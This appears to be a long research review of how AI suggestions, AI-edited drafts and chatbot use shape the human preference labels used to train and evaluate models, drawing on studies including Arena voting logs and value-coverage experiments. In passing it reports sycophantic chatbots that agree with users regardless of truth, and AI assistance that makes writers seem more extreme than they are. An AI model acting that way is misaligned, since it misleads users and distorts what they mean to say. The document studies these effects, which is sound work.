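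### Grading a model against labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues next treated the majority labels from each group of annotators as an answer key and scored the same model answers against each key. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are in the key with the share of the key's tags that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the key from unassisted annotators, but each model scored 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its own suggestions. GPT-4's score on one theme, health education and support, rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

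A simple calculation for preference labels shows why this evaluation is circular. Suppose a model agrees with unaided raters on a share u of comparisons, and assisted raters adopt its suggestion outright with probability a on every item. Its measured agreement with the assisted labels is then

a + (1 − a)u

At u = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the score is 0.8. As a approaches 1, the score approaches 1 no matter how poor the model is, so a developer could mistake the raters' compliance for the model's accuracy.

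The effect can also reverse a comparison between models, because the assisted labels include some of the suggesting model's answers. Suppose the suggesting model agrees with unaided raters 65% of the time and a rival agrees with them 70% of the time. If the two models agree with each other on 65% of pairs and a is 0.3, the suggesting model scores 75.5% against the assisted labels and the rival scores 68.5%.

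Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may not fully solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators, so labels made with GPT-4's help would probably inflate Llama's scores too.

Part of the increase in scores could be legitimate if the suggestions helped annotators notice themes they would have missed. Higher agreement with the model doesn't show whether this happened, and neither does higher agreement among annotators, since they all saw the same suggestions. A better test would be to compare both sets of crowd labels with those of the community workers who created the New York themes, who had also labelled excerpts from the conversations. The simplest safeguard when evaluating a model is to have raters label a separate set of items without suggestions.

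Schroeder and colleagues note that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that specialists or people close to the community might reject more suggestions. Different pay could also change how quickly workers accept them. The effect may therefore differ in size for expert raters, but the circularity would remain wherever they adopt some suggestions.

### Editing a draft until it expresses an opinion

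Some annotators edit a model's draft instead of writing a demonstration themselves. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how well text edited this way still represents the person. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, and for each proposition listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, with the model and the input chosen at random. Participants had to edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

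Participants changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. Asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion, they chose the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, with no preference in the rest. Just over half of those who chose the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They had already written their own paragraph, so a wish to avoid effort can't explain the choice, though it may explain why they edited so little.

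Another 10,017 people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that participants had liked less than their own. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. Readers found the text 23.4 points more informative and saw slightly less anger in it. They also thought the writers were better educated and richer. On 22 of the 29 qualities measured, readers' ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for human ones.

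Some of this distortion may be improvement. Röttger and colleagues measure distortion relative to the impression made by the writer's own paragraph, so if that paragraph expressed a strong opinion weakly, the AI version could have conveyed it better. But on average, writers rated the acceptability of AI making them seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Clearer expression also wouldn't explain why readers inferred a higher income.

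The three models had nearly the same average effect on the rating scales, between 8.6 and 8.8 points, and no two of them shifted a quality significantly in opposite directions. Replacing one model with another would therefore change the ratings much less than removing all three. The effect averaged 10.5 points when a model received only the agreement rating, but 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" the writer's full paragraph and 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" it. A worker who asks a chatbot only to polish a demonstration could therefore still change how its author comes across.

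A second study, with 669 writers, randomly assigned some to see notices that AI tends, for example, to make opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. A third study generated several drafts and used two reward models to select the one expected to misrepresent the writer's position least. This reduced the exaggeration of opinions by 55%, but writers preferred the AI version to their own only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without this selection.

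The third study raises a problem for preference data. If the drafts people like also tend to make them sound more extreme, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour that tone, even though people object to it when asked directly. Röttger and colleagues suspect that earlier training on human ratings helped produce the distortions, because raters may have preferred answers that sounded confident and upbeat, but their experiments don't test this.

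People might edit more carefully when a text has real consequences for them, and political paragraphs differ from most demonstrations. The participants had also written down their own opinion before seeing the draft, which many annotators don't do. Annotators who start from the model's text have no earlier version to compare it with and might change even less, although the study didn't test this.

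### The case for assistance

A model with suitable tools can help raters check a claim or a piece of code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used such help in a project that assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources. It measured how often several ways of labelling agreed with an existing human-verified set. "Objective" pairs have a fairly clear basis for choosing, such as a correct calculation.

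| Who or what made the labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

Models with human curation beat unaided people by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs. The comparison also provides little evidence about anchoring, because Liu and colleagues describe the third and fourth methods as human-guided labelling by models, which differs from showing a person a suggestion and letting them decide.

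The way the team made the reference set also favours assistance. Before annotators judged a pair, models had written a description of what a good answer should contain and a guideline for choosing between the two responses. For many objective pairs, a model had also marked the responses as correct or incorrect. Annotators could edit the description and guideline, use a search engine and ask leading models for help, but they were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model. Unaided people were therefore trying to match judgments that others had made with model help. If a model had misled the reference annotators, an unaided person who got the answer right would be counted as wrong.

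The fourth method had a further advantage because its prompts included similar pairs from the reference set with their verified labels. A model could learn the reference annotators' particular habits from these examples, as well as good judgment. The team also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide, which removed many cases where people might reasonably differ.

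A separate test provides better evidence for assistance because it measures how well reward models perform when trained on the labels. The same annotators curated three comparable sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help. The starting reward model's average benchmark score was 71.0. It rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had the model-written descriptions and guidelines, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and model assistants. Before curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could easily be due to differences in the data, but the last gain is much larger.

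The benchmarks include mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, so the gain is less likely to reflect only agreement with the annotators' own tools. However, GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the benchmarks, and an average across them can't show how much the help improved subjective judgments. In another test, curation by models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation.

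On questions of taste, this procedure can produce labels that don't match the raters' own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators followed preset criteria instead of giving their own preferences, and that this may miss minority views. For example, a model-written guideline for the career prompt might ask for an encouraging, well-organised answer. A rater who prefers five plain lines would have to choose B to follow the guideline, and the dataset would record a human preference for headings. Human reviewers gave 500 sets of these model-written criteria an average rating of 4.03 out of 5, but because they were judging criteria already in front of them, they may have accepted standards they would not have written themselves.

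A developer could keep much of the benefit of suggestions by asking raters to choose before they see the model's suggestion, then letting them revise their choice and storing both answers. The revisions would correct some factual mistakes, and the first answers would serve as unassisted labels. This would take raters more time, and those who expect help might put less thought into the first choice.

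### Are judgments formed on the spot easier to shift?

Raters who see no model suggestion may still lack a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research. Some survey respondents answer despite having no opinion (a "non-attitude"), and others construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests, one person rated one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0. On three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

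Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of whether the request was harmful. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a majority of ratings above 50 as a judgment of harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the judgment for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of both counts, which would imply about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters reversed about 11% of the judgments.

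Filtering out the less consistent half of raters may also remove a point of view, since they rated requests as less harmful by an average of 13 points. The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of requests. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who rates all privacy questions similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

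It seems plausible that a model's suggestion would have more influence on a preference someone is still forming. A rater who builds a judgment from whatever comes to mind will probably give extra weight to a reason the model just gave, and a rater with no opinion may accept the suggestion to finish the task. This is an inference from the two lines of research. Schroeder and colleagues found large shifts on a task where people often disagreed, but people can disagree even when each person's judgment is stable. Some raters with no opinion might also click without reading the suggestion, which would weaken its effect.

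If the inference is right, suggestions could lead raters with no real opinion to make the same errors instead of answering mostly at random. Their answers would look more consistent but contain no more information about what people want.

People may form unstable judgments on the spot, and these may be easier for a model's suggestion to shift. To test this, an experiment could have raters judge the same pairs of responses twice without help, several weeks apart, to identify which judgments are stable. In a third round, raters would see a suggestion that names A or B at random. The suggestion's pull is the share of raters who choose A when it names A, minus the share who choose A when it names B. If the hypothesis is right, the pull should be larger on pairs where raters changed their minds between the first two rounds.

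## Voting records and trials on how chatbot use changes raters' standards

A suggestion affects one judgment, but months of chatbot use may change the standards a rater applies to every judgment. Such use could raise the rater's acceptance threshold, so that neither answer to the career prompt seems good enough any more. It could also shift the rater's taste toward the way models write, so that someone who once preferred the five plain lines now prefers the answer with headings.

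A higher threshold and a change in taste affect a dataset differently. Let q_A and q_B be the quality that the rater perceives in each response, and let r be the threshold. The rater rejects both responses if even the better one falls below r, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising r leads to more rejections but doesn't change q_A − q_B, so the rater still prefers the same response. A change in taste alters q_A and q_B themselves and can reverse the choice. The field evidence for a rising threshold is fairly good, at least on one website, but the evidence on taste is limited and mostly indirect.

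### Votes on models that did not change

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies update models without changing the product's name. To find out whether raters' standards also change, a researcher needs people to judge the same model versions over a long period without knowing which models they are.

The public voting site Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, comes close to this. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only "frozen" models, which are either dated releases that the vendor presents as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, or models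 with a single published set of weights. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing product, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

The raw share of "both are bad" votes would be misleading because better models kept joining the site. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% for a strong pair, and 80% of votes are on the weak pair. The overall share is 26%. If voters later reject both answers five percentage points more often for each pair, but 80% of votes are now on the strong pair, the overall share falls to 19% even though voters have become harder to please.

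Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself, using this equation for every vote:

BothBad = α_pair + β × months + error

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The pair fixed effect, α_pair, gives each pair of models its own baseline, which accounts for how good the two models are. The coefficient β is the average monthly change in the rejection rate within pairs. The team added characteristics of the prompt in some versions of the regression.

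They estimated β at 1.71 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about ±0.35, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. The rise is also visible without a regression. Among the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the rejection rate rose in every pair, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The pace of the rise is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month would total about 26 points over the 15 months, but the month-by-month estimates rise only 17.8 points overall. This is about 14 points a year, compared with the 21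 that Chen and colleagues quote.

The models improved a great deal over the same period. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes. Yet voters chose "both are bad" about as often in the last month (20.6% of votes) as in the first (19.4%). These percentages cover all votes, including those on models that may have changed.

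Voters' choices between two answers were steadier. The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties hardly changed. When voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's 66.7% of the time. The team defined the stronger model by its wins and losses over the whole period. This share had no trend in 2024. The margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, during which rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the share fell in the first months to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed four to six points below that level. Those early months had few votes, but the drop is a reason to treat the stable ranking as a finding about 2024 only.

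A higher threshold would not necessarily keep the stronger model's share stable. Suppose 80 of 100 votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets 54 of them, or 67.5%. If ten of those 80 voters, evenly split between the two models, reject both answers instead, the stronger model keeps 49 of 70 votes, or 70%. The flat share in 2024 therefore suggests that the votes that became rejections had favoured the stronger model about as often as the other votes that picked a winner.

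### Harder questions or harsher voters?

The most serious rival explanation is that people began asking harder questions, which the same model may answer less well. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language of the prompt, for code and mathematics, and for seven difficulty tags, such as whether a prompt needs specialist knowledge. After these adjustments, the rise was only slightly smaller, at 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts in single-turn conversations, and the team also found a rise in each of the seven most common languages.

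These checks offer limited reassurance because the prompt characteristics, together with the length and number of turns of the conversation, explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Adjusting for such weak predictors cannot remove much of the trend, whatever is causing it. Chen and colleagues also calculated how strong unmeasured differences between prompts would have to be to explain the rise. If measured and unmeasured features together could explain 10% of the variation, and the unmeasured ones distorted the trend as strongly as the measured ones, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month. Under the same assumption about distortion, the features would have to explain 23% of the variation to remove the rise. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could account for some of it. The public log contains no prompt text, so nobody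 can use it to compare votes on identical requests.

A company might also change a model's hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues looked for this by tracking answer length, which was stable for only eight of 40 models. For pairs of those stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, clearly above zero but lower than the main estimate. Such changes may therefore have added to the rise, but the stable models also cover different months, which could explain the gap instead.

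Programmers also edited the site's voting page 56 times during the period. Between edits, rejections still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on whether the team counted every edit or only the eleven largest. In the log's last week, daily traffic rose by almost 30% and the rejection rate for fixed pairs rose by 8.7 points. People's standards probably didn't rise that much in a few days, so something else apparently can affect these votes. Without that week, the main estimate falls to 1.56.

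The rise also appears when the same voter is compared over time, so new kinds of visitors can't be its only cause. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appear over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the team compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models, more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points, with a wide margin of error because only 11,642 votes qualified.

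However, each identifier is a scrambled network address. A family or a university department can share one, and a person's address can change. If harsher users gradually replaced milder ones at the same addresses, individual voters would appear to become harsher. It seems unlikely that this happened at enough addresses to explain the whole result, but the team could not confirm that votes under one identifier came from one person. People who return after several months may also differ from those who vote once and leave.

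Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher. In the first recorded vote from each identifier, the chance of a rejection rose by 1.25 percentage points for each later month of arrival. These voters had no earlier votes on record, so they could have formed their standards by using ChatGPT or another assistant elsewhere. But some were probably returning voters with new addresses, and the people who discovered the site in 2024 may always have been more critical than the enthusiasts of 2023.

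It is unclear whether chatbot use caused the change, because the log doesn't record what voters used outside the site. Within a given month, votes by people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. This fits the idea that experience makes people stricter, although frequent voters may be stricter to begin with. Because the site, not the voter, picks the models, Chen and colleagues could also test whether meeting a stronger model in one vote made the voter harsher in the next. They found that it did not, so a rise in standards would have to be gradual. The average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line over time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months, such as people's skill at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

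That skill matters because voters who read more closely would also reject more answers, since they would perceive lower quality even if their threshold stayed the same. Chen and colleagues say that the votes cannot show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely. Closer reading should make voters better at telling a strong answer from a weak one, which should raise the stronger model's share, but that share stayed steady in 2024. This is only weak evidence for a higher threshold, because close reading might also expose flaws in both answers equally.

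On balance, Arena's voters probably became harder to satisfy. It is reasonable to infer from the timing and from the newcomers that chatbot use caused this, but nobody has shown it directly.

The result may not fully extend to paid raters. Arena's voters are volunteers who seek out a site for comparing models, so they probably follow new releases more closely than most people. Paid raters also have guidelines. Telling them to reject any answer with a factual error might hold their threshold steady, but telling them to reject answers that aren't "good enough" leaves the threshold up to them. The log ends in August 2024, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models of the following two years. Standards may have kept rising with those models or levelled off.

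### Frozen reference pairs

Tracking rejections separately for each model would be misleading for most models. Chen and colleagues examined 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, rejections on their own pairs rose significantly, so the models appeared to be getting worse even though they had not changed. The average rise was 1.40 points a month.

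The team then tried to remove the drift by using other models as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they estimated how rejections changed from month to month on all frozen pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this from the change on the model's own pairs. For example, if voters reject both answers on a model's pairs 20% of the time in January and 27% in June, while rejections on the reference pairs rise by six points, the adjusted increase is one point. In the real data, the adjustment cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

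The reference pairs did not include the model under test, so the adjustment could not succeed just by fitting that model's own votes. Its success shows that the drift was largely common to all the models, but not that the voters caused it. If everyone's questions had become harder, rejections would also have risen on the reference pairs, and subtracting them would have worked just as well.

This helps a developer who only wants to know whether a model has changed, since the adjustment removes any shared influence without the developer having to identify it. To isolate the raters' standards, the developer would also need to keep the questions the same. Chen and colleagues suggest saving a set of prompts and answers and mixing them into the raters' normal work. If raters reject more of these identical items in June than in January, the difference can't be due to the questions or the models.

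### Why labels from different dates may not mix

Preference data can include absolute labels, such as "acceptable" or a score out of 100, as well as choices between two responses. A developer who combines absolute labels from different years may be combining labels that raters gave under different standards.

To see how large the error could be, suppose that the probability of accepting a response follows the logistic curve used for comparisons:

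P(accept) = σ(s − r)

Here s is the quality of the response and r is the raters' threshold. Suppose also that raters reject the same response 15.5% of the time at first and 23.3% later, as with the fourteen Arena pairs. Then s − r falls from 1.70 to 1.19. A model fitted to these labels without dates would treat the drop as a difference in quality. If raters judged two equally good responses, one in each period, their fitted scores would differ by about 0.5, and the usual formula would predict that people prefer the one judged earlier 62% of the time.

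The error consistently favors older models' answers, because newer models' answers tend to be labeled later. A new answer that was half a point better than an old one would receive about the same score. Pooled absolute labels could therefore hide progress, as Arena's overall rejection rate did.

In a direct comparison, the rater judges both responses on the same day, so the threshold cancels:

(s_A − r) − (s_B − r) = s_A − s_B

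This is why a rising threshold should do little harm to ordinary preference labels, and Arena's steady choices in 2024 are consistent with this. It could still do some harm, because a developer who trains only on choices discards the "both are bad" votes. As those votes grow more common, the remaining comparisons come increasingly from requests that the models handled well.

Giving each period its own threshold can repair the absolute labels, but only if raters judge some of the same items in both periods. Without that overlap, stricter raters and worse answers would explain lower acceptance equally well. Frozen reference items provide the overlap. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking, for every pair, which response is better and whether each is acceptable.

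Developers may not want to remove all of the drift. If people now expect more from an assistant, recent labels describe what they want better than old ones do. A rater who becomes stricter is also not necessarily contaminated. Someone who rejects vague career advice after seeing specific advice has learned what is possible. Such labels would differ if there were no models, but they depend on how good the models have become rather than copying what the models prefer.

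### Trials that change whom people turn to

A trial that assigns people to different kinds of chatbot use can separate the effects of that use from other changes over time, which can't be done with Arena's log. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with the topic assigned at random. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a person. They could choose both. The table gives the results for the 981 people in the analysis.

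| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a person, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of daily chatbot use changed people's preference when they talked about personal matters or could talk about whatever they liked, but not when the conversations stayed impersonal.

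The trial has a weakness that affects the size of the shift. It enrolled 2,539 people, and most of those missing from the analysis had skipped daily tasks or surveys. The groups also differed before the conversations began, at 31.6% for the personal topics and 20.2% for the non-personal topics, a larger gap than chance would usually produce if the three groups were about equal in size. Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference after adjusting for the initial answers, but people who enjoyed confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to finish.

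Two shorter experiments by the same team had similar results. Participants were randomly assigned to describe an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The AI generally got higher ratings than the human listener only from participants who had said beforehand that they wanted an AI, although a model's empathy scores for the AI's messages did not differ between those participants and the rest. A person's attitude to chatbots can therefore change a rating without any change in the text. This matters less in ordinary preference data, where models wrote both answers and the rater usually knows it.

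Other researchers have varied how the chatbot behaves. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users and supports their views whether or not they are right. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Some discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and others used none. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70.

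Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot can raise the standard by which people judge their relationships. This resembles the threshold claim, but it concerns relationships rather than answers. The trial's closest evidence on raters' standards is the ratings participants gave after every session. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, while other ratings, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. Either a small rise in standards or boredom could produce that pattern.

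In a separate test, 500 people talked briefly with unlabeled chatbots of all three kinds and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. This is a concern for preference data because raters who simply pick the more pleasant conversation will reward agreement. But the test took place on a single occasion, so it doesn't show that earlier chatbot use created the preference.

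Neither team measured what raters consider a good answer. Someone who confides in ChatGPT more often after a month may still prefer five plain lines of career advice to a page with headings.

### Does experience with chatbots change taste?

Voters' choices on Arena have stayed steady, but this is little help in judging whether chatbot use changes raters' standards. Models wrote both answers, so voters could have come to like headings more without favouring the stronger model more often.

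A direct test would assign some people to use chatbots for several weeks and others not to, then have everyone judge the same saved answers. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test for thresholds, in which some people use stronger models and others use weaker ones. Adding pairs with the same content in plain and chatbot-like layouts would also test for changes in taste. A brief search found no completed experiment of this kind, though one may exist. The available studies mostly compare people who already differ in their experience, and several found little or no effect.

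PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, records how familiar each rater was with language models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed its ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.9 points higher, and in refusals or disclaimers with a score 2.1 points lower. The raters therefore rewarded some features common in chatbot writing, but these results don't show whether raters more familiar with language models rewarded them more.

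In the first of two relevant analyses, Chen and colleagues tested whether raters who say they care about a quality, such as factual accuracy, give more weight to signs of it in the text. They detected no difference in how closely the two matched between people who were very familiar with models and people who were not, or between frequent and infrequent users. But a rater could grow fonder of headings without any change in how well their stated priorities match their ratings, which is all this analysis measures.

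The second analysis is more informative. A formula with the same weights for everyone correctly predicted which of two responses a rater would score higher 65.8% of the time. When the team let the weights on length, headings and other features vary with the rater's demographics and AI experience, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points. If experience strongly changed what people reward, accuracy should have risen, so a large effect looks unlikely in this group. A small effect is still possible, because the team added experience and demographics together, and irrelevant demographic details could have hidden a modest benefit from experience. Only about 10% of the raters said they were unfamiliar with language models, so there were few people for comparison. ChatGPT was also barely a year old, which may be too short a time for tastes to change.

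Following individuals over time would avoid comparing different kinds of people, but it would need far more ratings than PRISM has. Raters seem to differ in how much they like long answers. But when the team randomly split each person's conversations, typically six, into two halves, the length preferences estimated from the two halves had a correlation of only about 0.02.

*PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 of the PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed each the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave. Of the 530, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, which suggests these stayed stable while chatbots changed rapidly. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words when shown them, and such descriptions are a poor guide to concrete tastes. In the PRISM ratings, the priorities people stated on the survey's scales were weak predictors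 of how much they rewarded length or headings.

Another null result comes from *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), in which raters judged answers to people who had asked for advice on Reddit. They rated the models' answers above the human ones on every quality measured, and their previous use of language models had little effect on their ratings overall. This counts slightly against the threshold claim, since heavy users should have been harsher if it were true. The overall effect doesn't show whether heavy users preferred the models' answers by a wider margin, which is what matters for taste.

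Short exposure to a kind of writing may even make people less likely to choose it, the opposite of a familiarity effect. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) read one version of a research abstract closely, then chose among three: human-written, model-edited and model-written. They tended to move away from the version they had read first. Reading one abstract is a poor substitute for a year of chatbot use, however. Overall, 45% chose the model-edited version, but the preference came from participants who had been told who wrote each version. The others showed no significant preference, so the result may reflect people's ideas about AI more than their taste in prose.

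People can also like model prose for reasons unrelated to using chatbots. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgments of readers with graduate training in creative writing to those of other college-educated readers. The general readers favoured AI-written passages by a wider margin, and they rated the writing quality of AI text above that of human experts even when the model had only been prompted, not trained further on an author's books. Literary training, or whatever leads people to seek it, seems to affect how much readers like such text. Chatbot use is therefore only one possible reason why a developer's raters might favour polished model prose. Comparing heavy and light users would not isolate its effect unless the two groups had similar reading backgrounds.

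## Tests of what raters can express when models write the options

Even a rater whose tastes no chatbot has shaped can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If a model writes four secular answers, a religious rater can only pick the best of them, and the dataset will record that sincere choice as a human preference for secular comfort.

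Collecting more labels of this kind doesn't help. Suppose a rater scores an answer as u + vt, where u is its general quality, t is how religious it is, and v is how much this rater values that. The choice between A and B then depends on

(u_A − u_B) + v(t_A − t_B)

When both answers are equally secular, t_A − t_B is zero, so v has no effect on the label. A devout rater and an atheist who agree about general quality will then give the same labels, and no reward model fitted to those labels can recover the difference in their tastes.

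### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how far this problem affects ordinary requests. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population. The team prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or help with stage fright. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four short answers to each. Meta's model Llama 3.3 wrote all four. One was its default answer, and the team picked the other three by hand from answers Llama had written to reflect contrasting values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them.

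For 70% of the prompts, the contrast came from one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first scale runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, authority and national pride) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy). The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security and are associated with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

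The team scored each choice 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's choices on each scale. In every country, people's averages spread widely around the midpoint, and the countries differed little from one another. The team also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

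Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model gives people the answer they would choose.

The 41% is also rough, because each person's score is based on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts used the two scales, or seven per scale if the split was even. The main analysis dropped every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. That leaves about three choices per scale for a typical American. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would score at or above the midpoint on both scales about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, random picking alone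 would produce a figure close to 41%.

Some of the variation among people is therefore probably noise, but a smaller exploratory study suggests not all of it is. About 200 people in each country wrote their own preferred answers to four prompts. When the team sorted these answers by the values they reflected, the same two scales stood out.

People picked the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where random picking would give 25%. The default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people with those values often had two suitable answers to choose from. Llama's default may also have read better than answers written to display a value. Counting choices of the default shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though a substantial group in each country still leans towards survival values.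 A developer who offered only default-style answers would therefore please many raters but learn little about the rest.

### How often four answers include the missing view

Preference datasets rarely offer more than four answers at a time. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of four-answer sets that contain at least one answer reflecting a given value. They report that in 60–80% of cases, the models produced no answer reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting survival values, in four attempts. Average coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values, which implies that 85% and 70% of sets, respectively, lacked such an answer.

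A simple formula shows how a rare kind of answer goes missing. If each answer independently has probability p of being traditional, all four lack that quality with probability (1 − p)^4, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^4

With four answers per prompt, a p of 4% gives a coverage of 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%, and a coverage of 30% corresponds to a p of about 8.5%. With only two answers per prompt, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, a p of 4% gives a coverage of about 8%. At that p, reaching 60% coverage would take 23 answers per prompt, which is more than raters would want to read.

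The formula is a simplification because it assumes p is the same for every prompt. If 15% of prompts always drew a traditional answer and the others never did, coverage would also be 15%, but sampling more answers would not raise it.

When coverage is low, few labels record the preference. Suppose a developer collects one label on each of 1,000 four-answer sets, and 30% of raters would choose a traditional answer whenever they saw one. With 15% coverage, 150 sets would include a traditional answer, and only about 45 labels would record that choice. On the other 850 sets, raters with this preference would give about 255 labels to answers they might have passed over if a traditional one had been available.

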